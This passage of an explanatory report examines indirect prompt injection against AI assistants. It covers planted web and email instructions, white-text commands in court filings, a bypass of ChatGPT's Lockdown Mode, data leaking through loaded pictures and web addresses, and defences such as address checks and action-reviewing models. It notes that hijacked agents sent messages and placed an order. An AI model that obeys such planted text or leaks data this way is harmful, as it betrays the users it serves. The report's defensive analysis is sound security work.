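In Unit 42's data, 14.2% of the instructions aimed to destroy data and 6.2% to make unauthorised payments. In the study by Khodayari and colleagues, damaging commands made up only about 1%, and payments weren't a category. Unit 42 gives no total number of pages, so its percentages don't show how common payment instructions are beyond the pages its systems flagged.

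Forcepoint published a similar list, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, in the same week as Google's scan. It describes ten live pages, including one with a request for access keys and one with a command to delete files. The $5,000 PayPal page is on both companies' lists.

Sewani writes that in every case an AI agent reads the page and a real-world action follows. But he presents only the planted text, with no record of an agent obeying it. The PayPal instruction would work only on an agent that has access to a funded account and can complete a payment. Zenity's researchers could not even get Atlas to press the final purchase button on Amazon.

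Some of the ten may not be criminal. The page with the request for an access key also has an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the term for the hidden answer in hacking competitions, so it could be part of a puzzle. Another page contains a request for a poem about corn. A third has an instruction labelled "AI funnies". Sewani reads the label as cover in case someone inspects the code, but the instruction could be a joke.

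Sewani also argues that similar wording on several sites suggests organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of all instructions, but they say their data doesn't show coordination. People may be copying sentences they have seen elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

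The security company Zscaler has described two campaigns that look more deliberate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that one used fake software documentation for a payment scam, while the other imitated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers first pushed their pages up the search results so that AI agents would be more likely to find them. There may be few such pages, but because attackers promote them, their number is a poor guide to how many agents visit them.

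### Phishing emails written for two readers

Emails that combine phishing with prompt injection have also begun to appear. Infosecurity Magazine covered research that the email security company Barracuda published on 7 October 2026. The message Barracuda examined used a password-protected attachment to bait the recipient and hidden text to target the AI assistant that summarises the inbox.

The email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge the sender's reputation. The attachment was encrypted, which made it harder for security software to inspect, and the password was in the message. Opening the attachment would have led to stolen login details or malware. If the recipient overlooked the email, the planted text could make the assistant describe it as genuine or urgent.

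An attacker loses little by adding such text, because the message is still an ordinary phishing email if the assistant ignores it. If the assistant follows it, the recipient gets a recommendation from a tool they chose themselves. Permiso had shown in early 2026 that an email could add a false alert to Outlook's summary of it, a flaw Microsoft has since fixed. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney also used hidden text to control a summary, but in a laboratory system without protections.

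Barracuda also described an invoice with hidden instructions for the assistant to list a change in a supplier's bank details as a priority task. An employee who trusted the list might then pay the attacker. The assistant doesn't need access to a bank account, because the employee makes the payment.

Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and the coverage mentions no victim or test of whether any assistant followed the text. *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) described an earlier sign of the method, a fake password warning whose hidden text was possibly aimed at automated security tools.

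Much of the hidden text in emails is meant to mislead spam filters rather than to instruct AI assistants. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) covers more than a million retail-themed phishing emails with hidden text of this kind. Microsoft (2026) explains that invisible characters, which can carry instructions to a model, can also disguise words that a filter looks for. Counting every email with hidden text as prompt injection would therefore greatly exaggerate the number of attacks on assistants.

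### White text in court filings

The court cases are the best-documented attempts by people without apparent hacking skills. In Brazil, two lawyers put white text on a white background in a petition. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) reports that the text instructed AI systems to contest the petition only superficially and not to challenge its documents. The court's system detected and blocked the command. *AI Prompt Injections* (Mintz, 2026) reports that the court treated it as an attempt to manipulate its AI tools and fined both lawyers.

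The other side normally contests a petition, so the command would also have made sense for an opposing lawyer's AI tool. Smith thinks opposing lawyers are more likely than judges to run a stranger's document through AI. They may use it to summarise evidence or build a timeline, and a slanted result could affect a client who never saw the document.

The American case is *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a Connecticut court, filed documents with instructions in white, 3-point type. The instructions were meant to make any AI that reviewed the documents side with him. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) says the text also addressed an earlier ruling by the court's clerk. According to Smith, the AI was supposed to treat that ruling as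 an error and correct it in Elliott's favour.

Judge Walter Spader found the text after noticing odd white gaps while reading the file on paper. On 6 August 2026 he took away Elliott's right to file electronically. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, describe this as apparently the first US decision to punish prompt injection aimed at a court. The court didn't use AI to review filings, so the instructions had no effect on its decisions.

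Both attempts failed, but only failed attempts are likely to be discovered this way. A better-disguised instruction might have left no white gap and triggered no filter. Two discovered cases are not enough to estimate how many others have gone unnoticed.

### Early warning or small nuisance

The web scans are good evidence that prompt injection has been a small nuisance so far. Instructions to AI systems are rare on public pages, most come from the site's own operator, and few models obeyed them. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that prompt injection on web pages is not yet a dominant threat, though it is common and persistent enough to deserve attention.

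The reports from Unit 42, Zscaler and Barracuda are better read as an early warning. They show people trying to manipulate assistants into aiding fraud, and Google expects the number and quality of attacks to grow as AI agents become more capable and attackers automate their work. The security companies sell protection against these attacks, so they have a reason to stress the danger. But their examples exist, and they include attacks that a search of Common Crawl could not have found.

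Neither the two scans nor the reports by Unit 42 and Forcepoint identify an ordinary user who lost money or data. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026) said in May that prompt injection had only a handful of documented victims, and Darktrace, also a security company, has little reason to play the problem down. Smith's December 2026 article used EchoLeak as its alarming example, which researchers had demonstrated and Microsoft had already fixed.

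The lack of known victims is stronger evidence against some harms than others. Someone who loses $5,000 will probably see it on a statement and complain, although they may never learn that an assistant was involved. Someone whose chatbot recommended the wrong hotel because of a hidden sentence has no reason to suspect anything. Stolen emails can also go unnoticed, especially when the data leaves from the assistant maker's servers, as in ShadowLeak.

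The nuisance reading currently fits the evidence from public web pages better. No comparable count exists for private mail. Google and Microsoft could come closest to providing one, since they run both large mail services and the assistants that read the messages. They could count how many emails contain instructions to an AI and how often their assistants follow them. Google has announced a separate study of prompt injection on social media, but its post doesn't mention one for email.

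## ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and other ways of switching features off

Users can't tell how likely their assistant is to read a planted instruction, because there is no count of attacks in private mail, but they can limit what the instruction could do. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is a single optional setting in ChatGPT that turns off or restricts features through which data could reach an outsider.

OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026 for large organisations, schools, healthcare providers and teachers. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) said that most users did not need it, but that some might, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. On 4 June the company began offering it to personal accounts and to Business accounts that customers set up themselves. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT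 to reduce data theft risks* (2026) lists the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, so people don't have to pay for it. OpenAI now says only that the setting "may be available" to eligible accounts, so some users may not find it.

### What Lockdown Mode changes

The restrictions below come from OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page.

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT reads only stored copies of pages, so results may be old or missing |
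| Pictures | ChatGPT can't fetch them from the web and may not show them in ordinary answers; users can still upload and generate pictures |
| Deep Research | Off |
| Agent mode | Off |
| Code made in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing window | Users can't allow it to connect to the internet |
| Files for data analysis | ChatGPT can't download them but can use files the user uploads |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | ChatGPT can't use live data from other services or make changes there if this conflicts with the mode's protections |

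When browsing in Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages, so no request that could carry private data leaves OpenAI's network. A copy may still contain a planted instruction, and the model may still follow it. Lockdown Mode mainly removes the outbound channel, one of the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

Lockdown Mode would have stopped ShadowLeak, because that attack needed Deep Research, which the mode turns off. It would do less against ChatGPhish, which puts a false security alert in a page summary. The planted pictures might not load, but OpenAI doesn't list links among the restrictions, so the alert could presumably still appear with a link to a fake login page. OpenAI warns that an instruction hidden in an uploaded file could still cause a wrong answer.

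Memory also stays on, so a poisoned file could presumably still plant a false memory, which might influence later chats after the user turns Lockdown Mode off. The name may lead people to expect more privacy than they get, since the setting doesn't affect whether OpenAI may use their conversations to improve its models. It also doesn't restrict network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

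How much functionality people lose in Lockdown Mode depends on what they use ChatGPT for. Someone who uploads contracts and asks for summaries would lose little. Someone who asks about today's news or wants ChatGPT to reorder groceries would lose the feature they need. OpenAI lets users turn the mode off for a single chat, but that chat may already contain the private material they wanted to protect. Opening a new chat for the web search avoids this problem.

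### The preview that got past it

In November 2026, the security company Check Point disclosed that a preview feature in ChatGPT had let specially written content get past Lockdown Mode and send out chat data. OpenAI had fixed the flaw on 18 September, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

This looks more like an oversight than a failure of the idea behind Lockdown Mode, which is to close the routes by which data can leave. OpenAI had left one open, and closing it did not require a model that can reliably recognise planted instructions, which nobody has yet built.

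Still, a setting that restricts a list of features protects users only if the list is complete, and OpenAI keeps adding features. OpenAI calls the restrictions deterministic, meaning that fixed rules in the software apply them whatever the model does, but those rules don't block routes that their designers overlooked. Microsoft had a similar problem when Copilot's page preview leaked emails.

The Hacker News also reports that a separate flaw in the same ChatGPT preview feature could let an attacker take over an account if the victim opened a shared chat and clicked once. Two serious flaws in one component suggest that OpenAI needs to check previews more strictly, but they don't show that switching off browsing or agent mode is pointless. OpenAI doesn't promise that Lockdown Mode will stop every leak, and lists enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques as remaining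 risks.

### Opening only addresses that are already public

Most people will never turn on Lockdown Mode, so they depend on protections that work by default. One of the most useful protections against data theft restricts which web addresses an assistant may open by itself. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains this restriction and why the company did not just make a list of trusted websites.

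Many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses, so an attacker can use a link to a trusted site to reach an untrusted one. EchoLeak and SearchLeak exploited a related weakness by sending data out through Microsoft services on the company's own list of trusted sites. A short list would also produce many warnings about harmless sites, and OpenAI fears people would get used to dismissing the warnings.

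OpenAI therefore checks the whole address instead of just the site. It keeps an index of addresses found by its crawler, a program that collects public web pages as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to anyone's conversations or accounts. Before ChatGPT opens an address by itself, the software checks whether that exact address is in the index.

If the first kitchen firm had planted an instruction to send the firm its rival's quote, the model might write an address on the firm's website that ended in the rival's price. OpenAI's index might well contain the firm's home page but would not normally contain this address, because the model had just made it up. ChatGPT would then try a different site or warn the woman that the link was unverified and might include information from her conversation.

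The check doesn't need to detect the injection or recognise the price as private. Disguising the price would not help the firm either, because the resulting address would still be one the crawler had never seen. The same trick did get private data past the check in Perplexity's Comet.

### The small leak that remains

The rule stops a model from writing private data into a new address, but the model can still choose between addresses that are already public. For example, it could open one page if the answer to a question about the user is yes and another if the answer is no. The owner of both pages can then learn the answer from which one the model opened, even though neither address contains anything private.

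The ZombieAgent attack on ChatGPT used this principle with a larger set of addresses. Each choice of address reveals only a little, so the method works better for leaking a short secret than a mailbox full of documents. Rehberger writes in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that such leaks are still possible and that OpenAI acknowledges them, but he calls the rule a significant improvement.

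He suggests barring an assistant from opening the same address twice in one session, or having it reuse a stored copy of the page for a few minutes. Either would make it harder to spell out a longer secret, but some information could still leak. When he wrote the post, he had not recently tested whether OpenAI already did this.

Rehberger also worries that OpenAI's developers may not apply the rule everywhere. An earlier version of the check was missing from ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps. A company can have a good rule and still release a new feature that doesn't follow it, and this failure is probably more common than a clever attack.

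A warning doesn't prove that an attack is under way. OpenAI gives the example of a link that could help the user find a car but would also reveal to the car-search service that they live in London. ChatGPT also asks for confirmation of every link to websites that have asked OpenAI not to catalogue their pages. The user has to decide whether the site needs the information. In some cases OpenAI shows exactly what ChatGPT would send, which makes that decision much easier than a general question about trust.

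Google has a similar rule for the Gemini agent in Chrome. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, says that Chrome restricts addresses written by the model to known public ones. Like OpenAI's check, this protects against data leaking through the address but doesn't make the page itself trustworthy.

### Google's layers

In Chrome, this rule is one of several defences, and Google expects each of them to miss some attacks. The company added them to the protections that Gemini already had in 2025, such as filters for emails and files. When one of those filters blocks something in a document, Google shows the user a notice with a link to more information.

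The most unusual of the newer defences is a second model that checks the main model's proposed actions. The main model reads web pages as it plans each step, so an instruction planted in a page can mislead it. The second model sees only a description of the proposed action, which it approves or rejects based on the user's goal. Because it never reads the page, an attacker can't address it directly. If a user asks for a T-shirt and the main model proposes opening their mailbox, the second model should reject the action.

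This works best for narrow requests. A broad request such as "deal with my emails" covers opening messages, writing replies and perhaps following links, so a harmful action may look like part of the job. Google accepts that the second model has less information than the first, but argues that its task is also simpler.

Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use for a task. In the full design, the agent can only read some sites but can also click and type on others. The main model can't add a site without approval from a separate check, which also doesn't read web content. If the agent never gets access to the user's bank, a planted comment on a recipe site can't make it read the balance. Google started with a simpler version, with a single list of sites where the agent could both read and act, to see how often the limits got in people's way.

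Chrome's agent tries to pause for the user's permission before it makes a purchase or payment or sends a message, much as other browser assistants do. Chrome always prompts the user for permission before the agent visits certain banking and medical sites or signs in with a saved password. The model can't read the saved passwords directly.

According to *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), Google can change a fixed rule quickly by editing a setting, but it has to retrain its filters on new examples. It can therefore block a newly reported attack with a narrow rule first and improve the filters later. The narrow rule may not stop a reworded version, which is one reason Google also generates variants of each attack to train on.

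Google measures its defences by running the same simulated attacks with a defence on and off. The method is sound, but Gavish gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much each defence helps. Zenity's attacks on Gemini in Chrome and the August 2026 tests of emails and invitations suggest that some attacks still get through, but they don't show how many the defences stop.

### Whether anyone can fix it completely

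Google does not promise a complete solution. Gavish writes that indirect prompt injection isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had published a similar warning on 8 December 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*, and OpenAI had said much the same two weeks later.

The Record reports that David C, who wrote the British warning, expects prompt injection to remain a "residual risk" that no security product can fully remove. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that can be tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. He says the fixes programmers use for this problem in ordinary software don't work for language models.

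OpenAI compared the problem with scams and social engineering. An AI company has some interest in lowering expectations, since people are less likely to blame it for a problem they believe can't be solved. The British centre reached the same view and sells no assistant, which makes the claim more convincing. The claim is still a judgement about current language models, and someone may yet design a system that keeps instructions and data apart.

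The usual reply is that users don't need a perfect fix, since people still use email even though nobody has eliminated phishing. OpenAI, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*, says it can keep reducing the real-world risk by finding attacks early, training models to resist them and adding safeguards around the model.

Layers of defence can help because filters and training make successful injections rarer, while limits on what an assistant can do make them less harmful. If a filter misses one attack in ten and the user wrongly approves one harmful action in ten, only one attack in a hundred would succeed, provided the two failures were unrelated. In practice they may be related, because a planted instruction could get past both the filter and the user by looking like normal office business.

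Fixed limits, such as the one on the purchase button in Atlas, work better against an attacker who can keep trying new wordings. But they cover only particular actions. A payment confirmation, for example, won't help someone who has already believed a false summary.

Switching features off works best against theft and unwanted actions, and much less well against misleading answers. It also limits what the tools can do. The British centre advises managing the risk in the way people design, build and operate these systems, which The Record says might mean limiting their uses. David C mentions one proposed solution whose author admitted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Lockdown Mode also gives up some capability for security, but less of it, and users decide when to turn it on.

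### What users can change

Users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude can each limit their exposure, but the settings cover different risks.

| Assistant | What a user can change | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Turn on Lockdown Mode, if available, under Settings, Security, "Advanced security" | Wrong answers, false memories and fake links |
| Gemini | Keep invitations out of Google Calendar until the user responds to them | Planted text in emails and in invitations the user accepts |
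| Copilot | Review saved memories and delete unfamiliar ones | Planted text in new emails and documents |
| Claude | Require approval before it sends an email; choose the mode in Chrome that should ask before acting | Misleading answers; Zenity's attack worked in the Chrome mode |

If a connector is optional, a user can also disconnect a mailbox or storage account after finishing the task that needed it. This is less convenient than leaving everything connected, but it prevents the assistant from accessing the account during unrelated chats. Disconnecting doesn't remove information that the assistant has saved in its memory or that remains in an old conversation.

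OpenAI also labels some features that use the network "Elevated Risk", and explains what each feature changes and when it makes sense to use it. OpenAI plans to remove a label once it considers the safeguards good enough for general use, so a missing label reflects the company's own judgement and doesn't guarantee safety.

### What only an administrator can change

An employee may not have these choices at work. In a company-managed version of ChatGPT, an administrator creates a Lockdown Mode role, assigns people to it, and decides which apps they can use and what ChatGPT may do in each. Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically turn all of these apps off, so an employee with the same setting as a personal user may still have a live connection to company files.

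OpenAI advises administrators not to enable untrusted apps for people in Lockdown Mode. For trusted apps, it considers reading less risky than writing, and it warns against letting ChatGPT write anything an outsider might see. The calendar attack on Gemini leaked private meetings this way, through a new event.

In Microsoft 365, administrators can also control Copilot's memory. Google Cloud says it is launching features that show companies' IT managers more of what AI agents do in Chrome. Such records could help a company investigate an attack, but an employee would still need a limit or a confirmation request to stop one in progress.

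## Which features widen exposure most

Switching off a feature makes a tool less convenient, so it helps to know which features add most to the exposure. The table compares six of them, using attacks described so far. The entries show what each feature has allowed, but some of these attacks no longer work because makers have since fixed many of the flaws.

| Feature | Who can place text there | What the user must do | Private data in reach | How data or actions get out | Whether the effect lasts |
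|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page summaries | The page's owner, or anyone who can post a comment or review | Ask about the page | The conversation and some network details | A loaded picture, or a link the user follows | For one chat, but the text stays on the page for the next reader |
| Document and mail reading | Anyone who can email the user or share a file | Ask an ordinary question | Mail, files and work chats | A loaded picture or font, or a link | Usually for one chat |
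| Pre-filled links | Anyone who can get the user to open a link | Click, and in some products press Enter | Whatever the assistant can open for that account | A loaded picture, a web address or a short program | Sometimes after the user closes the assistant |
| Memory | Anyone whose file or link reaches the assistant | Answer a harmless question, or click | Saved notes and whatever the user types later | Changed answers, or a leak if an outbound channel is open | Until someone deletes the note |
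| Connectors | Anyone who can email or invite the user | Connect an account, then ask an ordinary question | Everything in the connected accounts | A web address, a new calendar event or a command to a device | Changes to the account remain |
| Browser control | Anyone who can post on a site the agent reads, or email the user | Log in to some sites and give the agent a task | Every account open in the browser, and sometimes local files | Messages, forms and orders | Messages and orders are hard to take back |

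An attacker needs little to exploit any feature in the table, often just an email address or a comment box. The features differ more in what they let the assistant access and do. A single attack can also involve more than one feature. ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, needed a connector, and its instructions arrived in an email.

### Switching off one feature at a time

One way to weigh the features is to ask of each attack whether it would still have worked with a single feature switched off. The count below covers twelve cases, two for each row of the table:

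- **Page summaries:** Bing Chat's leak of 2023 and ChatGPhish's false alert
- **Document and mail reading:** EchoLeak and the Word document that stole an email
- **Pre-filled links:** SearchLeak and Reprompt
- **Memory:** the Einstein biography that made Copilot leak secrets, and the "Summarize with AI" buttons
- **Connectors:** the invitation that switched on a boiler, and ShadowLeak
- **Browser control:** the WhatsApp messages and the Amazon order that Atlas sent

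Most attacks depended on several features at once, so the numbers add up to more than twelve.

| Switched off | Attacks stopped | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text that other people wrote | 9 | All except SearchLeak, Reprompt and the buttons |
| Every outbound channel | 8 | All except the false alert, the buttons, the boiler and the Amazon order |
| Access to mail, files and other accounts | 7 | EchoLeak, the Word document, SearchLeak, the boiler, ShadowLeak, the WhatsApp messages and the Amazon order |
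| Acting in other services | 3 | The boiler, the WhatsApp messages and the Amazon order |
| Pre-filled links | 3 | SearchLeak, Reprompt and the buttons |
| Memory | 2 | The Einstein biography and the buttons |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. The WhatsApp messages count as both an action and a way for data to leave, while opening a web page counts only as a way for data to leave. Reprompt took further instructions from the attacker's server. Using an assistant that couldn't read web pages would have limited the attack, but the link alone could still start it.

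Reading other people's content ranks first almost by definition, because that is how indirect prompt injection reaches an assistant. The only attacks that didn't need it began with a pre-filled link. The nine attacks are therefore a poor guide to what people should switch off, since an assistant that reads nothing from other people can't summarise a page or an inbox.

The count also doesn't measure how often these attacks happen. Researchers staged eleven of the twelve, and companies used the other, the buttons, for their own ends. Researchers choose which products to test and which results to publish, and stolen emails probably make a more convincing demonstration than a slanted hotel recommendation. The order also depends on which attacks are included. If the CoSnitch test that retrieved an email from a connected Gmail account replaced Reprompt, removing account access would stop eight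 attacks, as many as closing the outbound channels.

### Closing the way out

Johann Rehberger's work on Copilot is the best evidence that the outbound channel widens exposure most. Seven of the twelve attacks stole data, and all seven would have failed without a way to send it out.

He singles out the outbound channel because makers can enforce a rule there, which is a narrower claim than saying the channel matters most. On Embrace The Red, he writes that the correct remedy is to work out the worst that could happen, then limit what an agent can do or allow only specified actions. He also warns that people relax their precautions as models get better at resisting attacks.

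Closing the outbound channel does not prevent false answers or unwanted actions, and Microsoft and OpenAI both found it hard to do. Few users can close the channel themselves, though ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode comes close to letting them. Restricting the channel is therefore more useful advice for the makers of these tools than for users deciding which feature to avoid.

### The power to act

Zenity's attacks on browser assistants suggest instead that the agents' access and autonomy widen exposure most. In Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam*, Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury argues that the flaws undo two decades of browser protections. He wants companies to be more deliberate about how much access and autonomy they give these agents.

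An AI tool's ability to act explains harms that involve no data theft, such as the boiler and the Amazon order. It also limits what the victim can do about an attack. A user can ignore a false alert in a summary, but a message sent from their WhatsApp account has already reached their contacts by the time the user finds out.

Yet only three of the twelve attacks depended on the assistant's ability to act. EchoLeak and SearchLeak needed an assistant that could search and answer, and they changed nothing in the victim's account. The count depends on what qualifies as acting. If opening a web page does, ShadowLeak and Reprompt raise the count to five. If saving a memory also does, it rises to seven.

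Even the higher number leaves out some serious thefts, so a tool's power to act is a better indicator of how much harm an attack can do than of whether an attack is possible. Bargury warns about access as well as autonomy. Even an agent that can press any button does little harm on sites where its user has no account.

### Access to private accounts

Some security professionals choose which AI tools to use mainly by what the tools can access. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert interviewed for CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, says he would love help with his administrative work but doesn't trust commercial agents such as Meta's Muse or OpenAI's Dots with his email, bank details or health records. He worries that others could exploit the agents, and that the agents could exceed their instructions even without an attacker.

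Access largely determines how much a victim can lose, as the difference between Reprompt and CoSnitch showed. It is also the factor ordinary users control best, at least outside work, because they decide which accounts to connect.

Connecting a mailbox adds more exposure than connecting most other accounts, because it supplies two of the three parts of the trifecta. A storage folder that contains only the user's own documents supplies one. People who connect both for the same task may not realise how different the risks are.

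Access explains much less about attacks that worked without it, such as ChatGPhish and the Einstein biography. It also isn't enough on its own for theft or unwanted actions.

### Reading that is on by default

A feature that most people never chose could do more harm in total than a dangerous one that few people use. The main products differ in how much they leave to the user:

| Product | On from the start | What someone has to set up or start |
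|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Reading the employee's mail, chats and files; memory | Nothing further by the employee, once the company provides it |
| Google | AI summaries in search; in many calendars, adding invitations on arrival | A task for the agent in Chrome |
| ChatGPT | Answers to pre-filled links for anyone logged in | A connection to Gmail or another account; a task for the agent |

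The entry for Copilot is the best documented. According to Embrace The Red, Copilot has two parts of the trifecta by default, and Microsoft's documentation confirms the default memory setting. Companies can change these defaults, so two employees using the same software may have different exposure.

Being built in also affects which assistant people use. PYMNTS's *The New AI Handshake* finds that Android users are more likely to use Gemini because it is part of their phone's software. But in the same research, AI embedded in other companies' apps and websites lost ground as the "most helpful" tool in six of eight groups of tasks.

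AI features that read content by default increase the number of people who could come across planted text. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 60% of US adults say they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. However, Khodayari and colleagues found few planted instructions on public pages, and the models they tested rarely followed them. A search summary also can't send an email. None of the twelve attacks targeted a search summary, so the 60% measures the size of the audience but not how many people an attack would fool or how much harm would follow.

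### How many people have connected their accounts

Reading web pages is the most common of these uses. Pew surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% use them daily. About four in ten adults use them to search for information. Marketplace's *Is AI solving the right problems for consumers?* (2026) reports that the vast majority of consumers use free chatbots, mainly to search the web, and don't run agents to manage their lives.

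Pew found that 44% of adults use ChatGPT, 24% use Gemini and 17% use Copilot. The Copilot figure is a poor measure of how many people use an AI tool that can read their work email, because many of them may use a version that can't open a work mailbox. More than 80 products now have "Copilot" in their name, according to Embrace The Red.

The most detailed figures on connected accounts come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. TechRadar quotes its 2026 consumer report as finding that "consumers" have given agents access to these services:

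| Service | Share |
|---|---|
| Email | 36% |
| Web browsers | 33% |
| Messaging apps | 31% |
| Cloud storage | 29% |
| Calendars | 27% |
| Health apps | 23% |
| Financial accounts | 20% |

Menlo Ventures has a financial interest in AI. The page that carries its report on business spending, *2026* (2026), congratulates Anthropic on its stock market launch "from your partners". The percentages could still be right, but it is unclear which group they describe, since "consumers" could mean all adults, people who use AI, or only people who use agents.

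The firm's earlier work, *2025* (Carolan, Martin and colleagues, 2025), drew on a nationally representative survey of 5,031 US adults, 61% of whom had used AI in the past six months. This doesn't settle the question, because a survey of all adults can still report some answers only for those who use the product.

A different survey makes it hard to believe the broadest reading, that 36% of all adults had given an agent access to their email. Rijo (2026), in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*, reports that only 8% of 7,675 US adults were using agentic AI in June 2026, less than a quarter of that share. The survey's publisher, Channel V Media, isn't a neutral source either, because it is a public relations firm that helps brands appear in AI answers. But a low figure for current use doesn't obviously help it sell that service.

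Three possible bases for Menlo's percentages give very different results:

| If Menlo's percentages describe | Email | Browsers | Calendars |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 36% | 33% | 27% |
| Only chatbot users (49% of adults, in Pew's survey) | 18% | 16% | 13% |
| Only agent users (8% of adults, in Channel V Media's survey) | 3% | 3% | 2% |

These calculations are rough because they combine surveys with different questions and dates. They show that the headline figure is not very informative on its own. The bottom row fits the 8% figure best, but its estimate would be too low if people with a connected chatbot don't think of it as an agent.

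Estimates of agent use depend on what people count as an agent. The consulting firm EY (2026) surveyed more than 18,000 people in 23 markets and found that 16% had used AI that acts without human intervention in the past six months, and 10% had used an agent to buy something. The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents* reports that in October 2026, 68% of 2,026 US adults said they used an AI agent at least weekly for a personal task. That is more than the share who used any chatbot in Pew's survey eight months earlier. Growth alone is unlikely to explain the difference, so many respondents probably counted ordinary chatbots or voice assistants as agents.

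SEON, which sells fraud prevention, also asked people what they would be willing to share with an agent. Of those asked, 34% would share calendar access and 15% would share financial information. These answers measure willingness, so they can't confirm Menlo's figures for access people have already given.

Pew's numbers are the most trustworthy of these, but they measure who uses chatbots, not who has connected a mailbox to one. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could count connected accounts directly, but until they publish those counts, any figure for connected mail, browsers or calendars is a rough guess.

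### Ranking by severity and by number of people

The severity ranking below orders features by how much harm one successful attack could do to someone who uses the feature. The other ranking orders them by how many people an outsider could reach through the feature, whether or not anyone has tried. In both, 1 is the highest.

| Feature | Severity | People exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Browser control | 1 | 6 |
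| Connectors | 2 | 5 |
| Document and mail reading | 3 | 4 |
| Pre-filled links | 4 | 2 |
| Memory | 5 | 3 |
| Page summaries | 6 | 1 |

Browser control ranks first for severity, and confidence in this ranking is high. An AI tool with browser control can access every site where the user is logged in and act there. Researchers have exploited this to send messages, place an order and take over a password manager. Blocking the tool's access to the outside world would make browser control unusable.

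Connectors rank above document and mail reading because some can change an account or control a device. Confidence in this order is low because an office assistant may be able to open confidential files from across a company, while a connector that can only read a little-used calendar exposes much less.

Pre-filled links are hard to rank because the damage depends on what the assistant can open. For someone with a connected mailbox, a link that runs its prompt automatically could be as harmful as any attack on a connector. Memory ranks lower because a false note usually does harm through later answers. However, the note lasts longer than most attacks and can make the assistant leak secrets if it has a way to send data out.

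Page summaries rank lowest in severity (moderate confidence). The assistant can't take much from the reader by itself, but a convincing false alert could still lead the reader to lose a great deal.

Page summaries expose the most people (high confidence). Searching for information is the most common use of chatbots, and page summaries don't require a connected account. They would still rank first if the count left out people who only read search summaries.

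Browser control ranks last, with moderate confidence. Channel V Media's 8% and EY's 16% cover every kind of agent, so the share who let one control a browser is presumably smaller. Gulf News describes adoption of AI browsers as modest, partly because many work slowly, taking one screenshot after another. Menlo's 33% for browsers would count against this ranking only if it describes a much larger group than current agent users.

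The middle of this ranking is much less certain. Pre-filled links come second because ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, accepts them and the user doesn't have to set anything up. Memory comes third because ChatGPT and Copilot both have it, though no survey cited here shows how many people leave it on. Document and mail reading could move up if many people use Gemini inside Gmail. Connectors could rank above document and mail reading if Menlo's figures describe all adults.

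The two rankings are almost reversed, largely because the more powerful features require more setup and trust, but that may change. In Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), a journalist who has long covered cybersecurity and was wary of giving agents access describes letting them sort email and fill in expense reports. PYMNTS's *The Money Prompt* reports that people increasingly connect assistants to bank and card accounts, although the share interested in letting AI manage their money fell from 20% in late 2025 to 16% in July to September 2026. If a large maker switched on browser control for everyone, the feature could move from last place to near the top in the number of people exposed, while remaining just as dangerous.
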